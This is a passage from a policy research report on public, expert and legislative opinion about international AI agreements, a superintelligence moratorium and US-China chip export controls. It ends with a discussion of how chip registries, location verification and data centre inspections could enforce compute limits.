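Support for restraint is much better documented. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reported that 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. It also found that 47% wanted AI companies in the United States to slow development, and another 30% wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

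Two weeks earlier, the pollster YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS. Most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The two polls disagree about stopping less than they seem to, because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a pause until systems had been evaluated, which is easier to support than stopping for good.

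Most respondents in the CBS poll also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. A country can slow down and stay ahead if its lead is large or its rival slows down too. An agreement could satisfy both wishes, and so could export limits that held China back. These answers don't show which plan, if any, respondents had in mind.

The wish to beat China is widespread among Americans but not very intense. In the AP-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, did not see why China's conduct should dictate America's. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important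 for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to call it extremely or very important.

Almost all of this concerns what the United States should do by itself. People who want American companies to slow down may hope China will follow, or may think a dangerous product should meet safety standards no matter who else sells it. Americans have also supported treaties on narrower subjects. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland found a bipartisan majority for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but respondents could support a ban without expecting China or Russia to sign it.

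### Chip exports

Opinion on compute controls is harder to find, because few people follow the rules on chips. Pollsters have mostly asked about the goal of keeping China behind, rather than whether the policies work. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, described by Swartz, covered both. A majority supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development, but voters were divided on whether current policies were achieving this, so some supported the aim without being convinced that the policies served it.

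In May 2026, American Compass asked 1,000 people about a more specific problem with export limits, whether Americans can do business with China's private companies without helping its military. Respondents first read that many would welcome an economic relationship with China but worry about sales that could help its military, and then had to choose between two answers. Thirty per cent said Americans can, because the companies are separate from the military. The other 70% said that the Chinese Communist Party controls both, so anything that helps one can also help the other.

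This is partly a belief about what kind of chip control could work. An exporting government might try to sell chips to Chinese companies while barring the army from getting them. Anyone who agrees with the 70% should expect some of those chips to reach the army anyway, and should conclude either that all sales must stop or that they are worthwhile despite this. The question doesn't measure how many people would want to stop all sales, or whether they think a complete ban could be enforced, since smugglers might get around that too.

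The 70% figure is also less reliable than it looks. The introduction raised the worry about the military before respondents answered, and the two published shares add up to 100%, so the results don't show how many people had no opinion. The result also helps American Compass's case for a complete ban on sales. The age pattern resembles the one on compliance, with 79% of the oldest generation choosing the view that the party controls everything, compared with 58% of Generation Z.

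### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

The most comprehensive study of attitudes to international institutions comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Respondents rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it is for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety. 48% gave the highest score, and 78% gave at least a 6.

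The researchers then asked two questions about competition. Seventy-two percent of respondents gave US leadership in AI a score of at least 6, and 37% gave it a 10. Concern about Chinese leadership was almost identical, with 72% scoring it at least 6 and 38% giving it a 10. The answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.56, but some people wanted America to lead without being especially worried about China.

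The researchers then asked respondents who they would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems as they are developed. The options, shown in random order, were a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, no oversight and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked either the multinational or the public-private partnership.

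Sargent and colleagues find it striking that a public so keen on American leadership favours partnerships over its own government. The wording could explain this. Nobody told respondents which countries would belong to the multinational partnership, so a person who wanted America to lead could imagine a group of allies led by America. A partnership that included China might have attracted far fewer people.

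The researchers estimated how each attitude changed the odds of picking a given institution rather than "none of the above", holding the other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. Each extra point on the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%, so a person who gave monitoring a 10 had nearly three times the odds of someone otherwise similar who gave it a 5. Each point raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 12% and had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a public-private partnership.

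Worry about China had a different effect. Each extra point of concern raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%, but had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues infer that competitive tensions may have to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States. Their figures support only the milder conclusion that worried respondents leaned towards American institutions without turning against a multinational one.

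People who chose a multinational partnership were saying whom they would trust if it existed. They weren't asked whether the United States or China would join one, or whether it could control what its members did elsewhere. Sargent and colleagues say their results bear on the feasibility of international governance, and they do in the sense that a government is more likely to sign an agreement its voters would accept. But the results don't show that the public believes international governance is feasible.

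The popularity of "none of the above" could mean two things. Sargent and colleagues treat it as a way of giving no opinion, and the pattern of answers lends this reading some support. Women and people who cared less about American leadership were more likely to choose it, and people in households earning under $25,000 a year chose it over either partnership more often than those in households earning over $50,000. People who have given the subject little thought would plausibly pick it to avoid choosing between the partnerships.

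But some of those who rejected every institution on RAND's list must have considered the options and disliked them all, though nobody can tell how many because there was no separate "don't know" option. Other surveys also found distrust. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one in five adults said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, as did about one in four of the highest scorers on the quiz.

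### Outside the United States

Pew's 25-country study gives some idea of whether people outside the United States would expect it to comply, which an American survey cannot show. The study asked about trust in both the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Fieldwork outside the United States ran from January to April 2025 and covered 28,333 adults. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 37% trusted the United States and 48% did not. For China, the medians were 27% and 60%. People trusted their own countries more, with a median of 55%.

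Trust in China to regulate AI varies widely by country. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it, and at least half also trusted the United States. In Japan, only 7% trusted China. The countries where distrust of China is highest include several whose cooperation on chips the United States needs. That distrust may make export limits easier to maintain and public support for a treaty with China harder to win.

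The EU is the closest existing thing to an international AI regulator, because its member states have accepted common binding rules. A median of 53% across the 25 countries trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Americans trusted the EU (43% did, 40% did not) about as much as their own country (44% and 47%), which fits RAND's finding that many Americans are open to institutions beyond their own government. Trust varied widely even among the EU's own members, from around seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands to around four in ten in Greece and Italy.

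Public confidence in AI regulation may rest on little knowledge of AI. In India, fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI, but 89% trusted their country to regulate it effectively, including 71% who had a lot of trust. Many of them are unlikely to have had any particular regulation in mind, and they were probably expressing confidence in their government. People in most of the countries surveyed seem to have done the same, since supporters of a governing party were generally more likely than others to trust their country on AI.

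Pew's 25 countries did not include China, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* covers students at elite universities there. They were optimistic about AI and, when asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, ranked AI that escapes human intentions below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Asked whether their government should regulate AI, 31% said it should and 6% said it should not, while most gave neither answer. Elite students do not represent the Chinese public, and they were not judging an international agreement. Still, their answers suggest that support for regulation in China need not come from fear of losing control of AI, the fear that Browne and Beall hope will lead Beijing to negotiate.

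### Doubt, or no settled belief?

People seem to want international AI agreements but doubt that they would be kept. In the 2024 poll, at least four voters in ten both wanted limits at home and had no trust in China to comply with an international agreement. In the 2018 survey, respondents favoured cooperation by a wide margin but were much more evenly split on whether it was likely. The gap between what people want and what they expect was wider among those who did best on the Future of Life Institute's quiz, which suggests that ignorance alone does not explain it.

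The other possibility is that most people have no settled belief about agreements and form one when a pollster asks. The share who answer "don't know" gives some indication. In a 2018 survey, 13% to 16% of respondents could not say how likely cooperation with China on AI was. Only 5% to 11% could not say how likely each of 15 global risks was, including natural disasters, recession and war. So people found cooperation on AI harder to judge than most familiar dangers. But a similar share (12% to 17%) could not answer the survey's other detailed questions about the future of AI, such as how likely it was to affect people's privacy or jobs, so the difficulty was probably that people were unfamiliar with AI, rather than with relations with China.

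The middle answer is a poorer guide to how many people have no idea, because some who pick it believe that the chances are even. In the 2018 survey, "equally likely as unlikely" was the most common estimate for all five kinds of cooperation, chosen by 22% to 26% of respondents. That is not much higher than the 16% to 25% who chose it for the global risks.

The share of "don't know" answers also leaves out people who give an answer without having a settled belief. The Indian results show how many people can do this, and some American voters changed their preference for limits during a single interview after questions about China. A question without a "don't know" option, like the one from American Compass, hides such people completely.

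In the 2024 poll, more voters had a view on whether China would comply with a hypothetical treaty than on what AI policy they wanted at home. Only 9% did not know whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply, while 15% did not know whether they wanted limits and 22% did not know whether rapid AI development at home or Chinese leadership in AI was the greater danger. Pew's American results are similar, with 11% giving no view of China as a regulator and 17% giving none of the EU.

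RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) draws on the same 2,000 people who answered the question about institutions. Respondents who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader views of China rather than fears about AI in particular. If so, much of the public's doubt about an AI agreement predates any thought about AI, and might also apply to a treaty on an unrelated subject such as fishing.

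Each reading is therefore right about a different belief. Many Americans firmly distrust China, and they apply that distrust to AI agreements when pollsters ask about them. Far fewer seem to have a view on what an agreement would contain, how inspectors would check it or what would happen to a country that cheated. Their distrust could lead them to reject any treaty with Beijing or to insist on strict inspections, and the existing polls can't separate the two groups. The polls also don't show how many Americans expect their own government to sign or comply.

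The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order* asked specialists more directly how likely it was, on a scale from very unlikely to very likely, that "by 2035, a multilateral treaty or convention will be in force" with legally binding obligations. The council's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports that more than 80% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected AI governance to be fragmented. The experts saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, though the council itself called that a dim prospect. The treaty question would need little rewording for the public, but it covers only whether states would sign. To learn whether people expect states to keep such a treaty, a pollster could describe it with inspections to half the sample and without them to the other half, and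 offer everyone a "don't know" option.

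## What legislators and officials believe

Almost nobody has put these questions to the people who would negotiate, ratify or enforce an agreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, came closest by asking a small European panel how likely robust global AI governance was by the end of the decade. Only five of the 22 people who answered were policymakers. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed far more officials. Their survey is most useful as evidence of how dangerous American practitioners think AI is and how ready they think institutions are.

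Speeches and testimony give reasons, which surveys rarely do, but they are weaker evidence than these surveys because politicians choose their public words with an audience in mind. The weakest evidence on feasibility comes from tallies of what members of Congress have said in public and from surveys of state and local politicians, which date from 2021 to 2023 and concern AI in general.

### A European estimate

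Ojanen and colleagues published a Delphi survey in December 2025 but ran it between April and June 2024, before President Trump returned to office. In a Delphi survey, a panel of specialists answers several rounds of questions, and the organisers use earlier answers to shape later questions. The researchers invited 203 people. The 22 who answered the first round were eight academics, seven people from think tanks and NGOs, five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and two people from industry.

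The panel rated how likely and how desirable it was that "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist by the end of the decade, through multilateral treaties or bodies such as the UN. The mean likelihood rating was 2.91 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Eight panellists thought such governance unlikely or very unlikely, six thought it likely or very likely, and eight chose the middle. The mean desirability rating was 4.38 on a matching scale.

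Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap" and found a similar one for citizen participation in AI policy. The gap is wide mainly because nearly everyone wanted global governance. The panellists' mean estimate of its likelihood was close to neutral, and it would have risen above 3 if a single panellist had answered "very likely" instead of "unlikely".

Panellists gave two main reasons for doubt. They thought geopolitical competition and the perception of an AI race made global governance harder, and they doubted that the UN could act effectively or quickly enough. In the second round, 19 people rated the importance of different forums for cooperation from 1 to 5. The UN scored 2.79, against 3.58 for agreements and treaties such as those of the Council of Europe and the OECD, so some of the doubt was about the UN rather than treaties in general. About four in five first-round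 panellists expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.

It is unclear what kind of agreement the panellists had in mind. When asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years, they gave a mean of 2.68, lower than their 2.91 for global governance. The two questions cover different periods, but some panellists must have imagined global agreements that would leave large models mostly unrestricted. The 2.91 is therefore mostly an estimate of whether states would sign something, and is weak evidence of whether they would agree to a cap on training runs or keep to one.

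### American national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Of these, 87% had served or were serving in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. The think tank's chief executive says the respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they probably know more about AI than most officials.

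These practitioners want international rules. When they rated a list of diplomatic and geopolitical risks from AI, they were most concerned about the lack of international norms for its military use. More than a third called this extremely concerning, and nobody gave that rating to any other risk. They also agreed widely on limits that an agreement could include. Nearly all (96%) said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% said AI should not start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states.

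Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that respondents broadly supported guardrails but had little confidence that institutions were prepared to deliver them. In written answers, some said that the government could not independently test AI systems and had to trust developers' claims. A government that cannot check the systems it buys would find it even harder to check a rival's. Others said that there was no procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision. Proposals like Beall's would need one, because they call for the US to open talks with China when there are signs of imminent danger. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

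Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections. The median practitioner put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, similar to the odds of nuclear war that President Kennedy reportedly saw in the Cuban Missile Crisis. But AI could escape human control without causing a catastrophe, and most practitioners saw less than a one in ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. Only 26% put the chance at one in ten or higher. If Finke is right, most of these practitioners are not yet frightened enough of AI to accept inspections.

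Many nevertheless think the risk is already too high. Of the 56 people who both estimated the risk of catastrophe and gave a maximum that society should accept, 61% gave an estimate at or above their maximum. Many of the other respondents omitted a figure because they were unsure what the maximum should be.

### Congress

Researchers have mostly had to infer what members of Congress believe from their public statements. One researcher spent a few hundred dollars using an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for what every member had said about AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored members on how seriously they took human-level AI, how much they worried that AI could threaten humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. A China score of 50 meant that a member cited China as one motive among others, and 100 meant that it was the only one.

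Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. About 20 members, from both parties, took human-level AI seriously. Most members who spoke about AI were thinking about China, and the most conservative were more likely to treat it as the only consideration.

The scores are rough. The researcher called the method subjective and noisy, spot-checked some of the scores, and found at least one small error in the quotations. A member with no public quotes may still have firm private views. Even accurate scores would measure only what members talk about, and a member can talk often about racing China without having considered whether a treaty could end the race.

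Bruce Westerman, a Republican from Arkansas, came closer to saying whether he believed restraint was feasible. He said that humankind might have been better off if nobody had discovered AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and the race was on. He apparently saw the appeal of restraint but thought it was too late.

A journalist at the Washington news outlet NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their statements and bills, then emailed every member to check. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view. This partisan split is recent. In 2024, a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations, and Don Beyer, a Democratic member, recalled a real push from both parties to act.

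The labels describe attitudes to AI, so they don't show what members think of treaties or chip rules. But partisanship affects whether the United States could join an agreement, because ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate and one party rarely holds that many seats. A Democrat who would vote for an AI treaty could reasonably doubt that enough Republicans would too.

Few people on Capitol Hill expect the current Congress to pass a federal AI framework, a much simpler measure than an international agreement. In an April 2026 poll, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11% thought a framework was likely to pass, compared with 43% for protections for children online and 37% for a law on cryptocurrency markets. Democrats (5%) were more doubtful than Republicans (18%). The question concerns domestic law, but few pollsters have asked people on Capitol Hill whether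 any AI policy is feasible. Another survey of congressional aides, reported in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, measured support instead and found that 57% wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules.

Aides seem even less ready to discuss a moratorium. An advocate who had met with congressional staff reported that proposals to ban or pause superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares" and end the meeting quickly. The advocate had not studied the matter systematically, but guessed that staff might be more receptive if they saw credible evidence that Britain, the EU and China would all join, since a major reason to oppose a moratorium is that it would let rivals pull ahead. If so, some staff reject the idea because they assume the United States would stop alone.

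Members of Congress can fear AI without thinking about international agreements. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that at the June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Dusty Johnson suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe, and was working on a bill requiring AI to be aligned with human values. An American law could keep an unsafe Chinese model off the American market but could not stop a Chinese company from building it.

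### State and local politicians before and after ChatGPT

The older surveys show that many politicians had thought little about AI's international side. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%.

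The officials answered "don't know" most often about international matters. When asked how AI would affect international conflicts, 26% did not know, and 24% did not know how it would affect the chance of a war between great powers. Of all respondents, including those who did not know, 56% expected AI to make such a war more likely. Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's effects, so these figures don't show whether officials think an international agreement could work. But officials who can't say whether AI makes war more likely would probably also struggle to say whether a treaty could prevent one. Over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs.

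For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They received 129 responses, about 2%, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. Of the respondents, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But when legislators ranked seven possible sources of advice on AI policy, Democrats placed intergovernmental bodies such as the UN and the EU higher than Republicans did. This may mean that Democrats would be more open to an international agreement, although a legislator can value the UN's advice and still doubt its power to enforce anything.

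### The House of Lords debates a moratorium

British peers have discussed the feasibility of an agreement more directly. In the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, Lord Hunt asked the government on 29 January 2026 whether it planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Ten members spoke before the minister and had about four minutes each, according to the official record (Hansard, 2026). The table separates what they wanted from what they thought possible.

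| Speaker | Wanted a moratorium? | Thought it achievable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt (Labour) | Yes | Yes |
| Baroness Foster (non-affiliated) | Yes | Yes |
| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | Yes | Yes |
| Lord Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) | Yes | Hard to agree and harder to enforce |
| Bishop of Hereford | Yes | Did not say |
| Baroness Neville-Jones (Conservative) | Yes | Not in the short term |
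| Lord Tarassenko (no party) | Did not say | No, unenforceable |
| Lord Patel (no party) | Preferred regulation | No |
| Lord Stevenson (Labour) | No | Little chance of an agreement |
| Lord Markham (Conservative) | Not if one-sided | Doubtful, because others could develop it in secret |

Six of the ten wanted a moratorium, but only three argued that governments could achieve one. Those three relied mainly on precedents. Hunt cited the arms treaties from his article and added a British example. In the 1980s Baroness Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The rule helped set a standard abroad. This supports the idea that governments can set limits before a technology arrives, but states were not competing for military advantage in embryo research.

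Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. He told the House that every country had signed it within two years. The treaty came into force within that time, but it did not include every country until 2009. It remains an example of fast agreement during the Cold War, though the chemicals its members gave up were ones that industry could replace. Foster wanted "verifiable commitments" from all the major countries developing AI, and thought Britain could bring them together because it had hosted the first AI safety summit and belonged to the Commonwealth.

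The doubters disagreed about what would go wrong. Neville-Jones, a former security minister, called a moratorium highly desirable but expected the United States to stand in the way while Trump was president. Markham worried about detection. He said North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they need huge facilities that other countries can observe. Superintelligent AI, he argued, would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so North Korea or even al-Qaeda might build it while the West held back. A new president could remove Neville-Jones's doubt, which resembles Marta's, but not Markham's, which resembles Tom's.

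Compute controls rest on the premise that training a leading model takes a great many chips. Markham's claim about resources conflicts with that premise, though his claim may become true as algorithms improve. He did not explain how a terrorist group would obtain enough chips today. Three days earlier, a peer quoted by Westminster Brief had started from a similar premise to Markham's, that people can do AI research almost anywhere, but drew the opposite conclusion, that regulation would have to be global.

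Tarassenko, an engineer, said he reached his view after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He is therefore one of the better-informed doubters, but he did not say what would make a moratorium unenforceable. Strasburger, who supported a moratorium as "our only hope", agreed that enforcement would be the hardest part.

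The debate is weak evidence of what peers in general believe, because they choose whether to speak. The three speakers who argued that a moratorium was achievable all mentioned the campaign group ControlAI. Hunt and Foster thanked it for its help, and Clement-Jones described its campaign, which he said more than 100 parliamentarians backed. Hunt and Foster also used some of the same material, including the ban on chemical weapons and Demis Hassabis's conditional offer to support a pause. ControlAI may have helped peers who already agreed with it, but the three speeches should not count as independent judgements.

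Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not say whether a moratorium could work. She said that existing regulators should oversee AI where people use it, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She also pointed to the ten-country network that the institute coordinates and to the Council of Europe's convention. She concluded that Britain would be safest if it became a global leader in developing and deploying AI. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, rightly treats this reply as a dismissal of Hunt's proposal, although Lloyd dismissed it by describing a different policy.

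Five days later the government showed that it did not regard superintelligence as remote. Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign among lawmakers (Fortune, 2026), asked when it might arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026).

### Chip rules and treaties

American lawmakers are more comfortable with chip controls than with treaties. In June 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Mast and Banks said their chip export bills had broad bipartisan support, although neither had become law.

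Mast said he assumes that if American chips go to Chinese companies, China's military will use them too. Anyone who thinks this way has reason to favour export limits and to doubt that China would keep a treaty. A person can therefore hold both views out of distrust, without separately judging whether either measure would work.

Supporting export limits while dismissing a treaty may look inconsistent, since both depend on knowing where chips are and location verification could help inspectors enforce either. A legislator who expected these checks to catch smugglers but rejected a treaty because nobody could find hidden chips would need to explain why the checks would work for one and not the other.

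A legislator can reasonably expect location checks on exported American chips to work and still think a treaty would fail because it would need China's consent and harder checks. The United States can order its own companies to track chips without China's agreement, but it cannot send inspectors into a Chinese data centre without permission. A treaty would also have to cover chips made in China, which American export rules cannot control, and inspectors might need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

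Failure also does more harm under a treaty than under an export limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that checks found 70 of every 100 chips that China had diverted or hidden. Under an export limit, China would have 30 chips instead of 100, and the United States would have given up only some sales. Under a treaty, finding the 70 chips would expose the violation, but China would still have the other 30 and might have gained ground while American developers were holding back. A legislator could therefore accept this failure rate for an export limit and reject it for a treaty, without changing their estimate of how well the checks work.

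This defence is limited because export rules also need consent from Congress, where Mast complained that new legislation scares his colleagues, and from the allies who make chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls also leave American companies free to build superintelligence, so a lawmaker who fears losing control of AI would need other measures too, even if export limits were much easier to enforce.

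The two measures can also support each other. In written testimony to the House committee, Beall (2025) made verification the condition for any deal with China. If Congress required location checks to stop smuggling, engineers would gain experience that treaty negotiators could later use, so even lawmakers with no interest in a treaty might make one easier to verify.

Europe's specialists show a similar preference for compute rules. In the second round of the Delphi survey, 11 of 19 panellists agreed that the EU should proactively regulate AI infrastructure, computing power and chips, and four disagreed. This result is hard to compare directly with the one on global governance, which was about what was likely rather than what the EU should do. Some panellists who supported compute rules also thought they might be difficult in practice, and Ojanen and colleagues warn that such rules could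 quickly become obsolete if models came to need less compute.

### Doubt, public positions and ignorance

Public statements alone seldom show whether a politician who calls a treaty unworkable believes it, finds it convenient to say, or has hardly thought about it.

There is good evidence that members of Congress manage how they appear on AI. When the NOTUS journalist asked members to check their labels, staff in several Democratic offices objected that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats ended up in a different category. Representative Dave Min had warned at a roundtable that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands", but later sent NOTUS a statement that began with AI's exciting innovations. Both statements may be sincere, but anyone who relied on only one would have misjudged him. A member's position on treaties could vary with the audience in the same way.

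Ministers have even less freedom to say what they personally believe. Lloyd was speaking for a government that wanted investment in AI and good relations with Washington, so her silence on whether a moratorium could work reveals little about what she thought. Confidential surveys are more reliable because respondents have less reason to protect a party or an employer. American national security practitioners who reported low confidence in institutions were therefore probably sincere, although the institutions were mostly those of their own government.

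Many legislators and staff also know little about AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll of British MPs conducted that June, found that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Three years later Mast called Congress an "old dog" that does not like new tricks, and said members who could not comprehend AI could not comprehend its threats. Another advocate, who held dozens of meetings with congressional staff in 2023, found that many had no settled opinion on AI policy and wanted to learn. Blank stares at a moratorium could come from people like these, or from experienced aides who understood the proposal and thought it politically hopeless.

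A doubt is more likely to be sincere when it is inconvenient for the person expressing it. Stevenson did not want the government to suppress superintelligence, so he had no reason to regret that an agreement was unlikely. Hunt wanted a moratorium and may have been too hopeful about it. Neville-Jones and Strasburger each admitted a serious obstacle to something they wanted, which makes their doubts the most credible in the debate. Neville-Jones thought the American president would refuse, and Strasburger thought enforcement would be harder than reaching an agreement.

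## Whether limits on computing power can be checked and enforced

Lord Markham doubted that anyone would notice a rival building superintelligent AI in secret. His doubt is partly about engineering, and researchers have examined that question closely since 2025. Their work helps show which beliefs about detection and enforcement are accurate, though it doesn't measure what people want or believe.

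Suppose a treaty prohibited training runs above 10^26 FLOP. In a large run, a chip such as the H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The H100 comes from Nvidia, the American company that designs most leading AI chips. One such chip would need nearly 8,000 years to reach the limit. Reaching it in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, while 10,000 chips would need about 289 days.

To enforce limits on computing power, inspectors would have to know how many chips exist, where they are, whether any are hidden, and what the known ones have computed. No single method covers all four, and some methods are much closer to being usable than others.

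| Method | What exists now | Readiness for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Export filings and private estimates of who owns chips | Proposal |
| Location verification | Demonstrations on H100 chips, and an Nvidia tool that covers over 100,000 chips | Prototype |
| Data centre inspection | American checks on exported chips | In use for export limits, a proposal for treaties |
| Satellite images and power use | Satellites, utility records and experimental software that recognises data centres | Usable for large sites |
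| Records of what chips computed | Security features in some chips, and research on checking methods | Partly prototype, partly proposal |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Programmes in other fields, and an American bill on chip smuggling | Nearly ready |

### Counting and locating chips

Nobody has built a registry that records every AI chip from the factory to the data centre that houses it. Koopmanschap and Barten think one would be feasible for new chips because few factories make them, and the parties could halt production at any factory inspectors could not track. Chips already in circulation are harder to register. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of them to a particular company, although it attributed 1.12 million of those to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. If one owner held them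 all, it could carry out more than 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that export paperwork is a poor substitute for a registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces American export limits, holds licence applications and shipping declarations. These records show what companies have shipped, but not what a data centre holds today. Many chips also pass through server makers, distributors and a large number of small resellers. Under American law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does with its chips unless Nvidia knows the reseller intends to divert them.

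In the most developed method of location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply, in which the chip proves its identity cryptographically. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 600 km away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a nearby chip was not in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because ordinary network delays can also cause it.

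Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100 chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software checks are close to ready, but tamper-resistant versions built into the hardware still need research.

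On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its commercial tool Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. Nvidia has given no timetable and has not explained exactly how auditors will check locations (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). The tool relies on software installed on the customer's own servers. That may be enough for a cloud company that wants to keep buying chips, but a treaty would need checks that worked against a government determined to evade them.

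A chip can respond to these messages only when it is switched on and connected. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips often sit in boxes at data centres for weeks or months (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). During that time, someone has to check on the chips in person.

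### Inspecting known sites and finding hidden ones

American officials already inspect exported chips by comparing serial numbers in a data centre with those on record. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but expensive. Inspectors don't need to check every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 30 of the declared chips, chosen at random, has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 30 are present is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 100 chips had been moved, the inspector would have a 26% chance with 30 chips and would need to look for about 300 to have a 95% chance.

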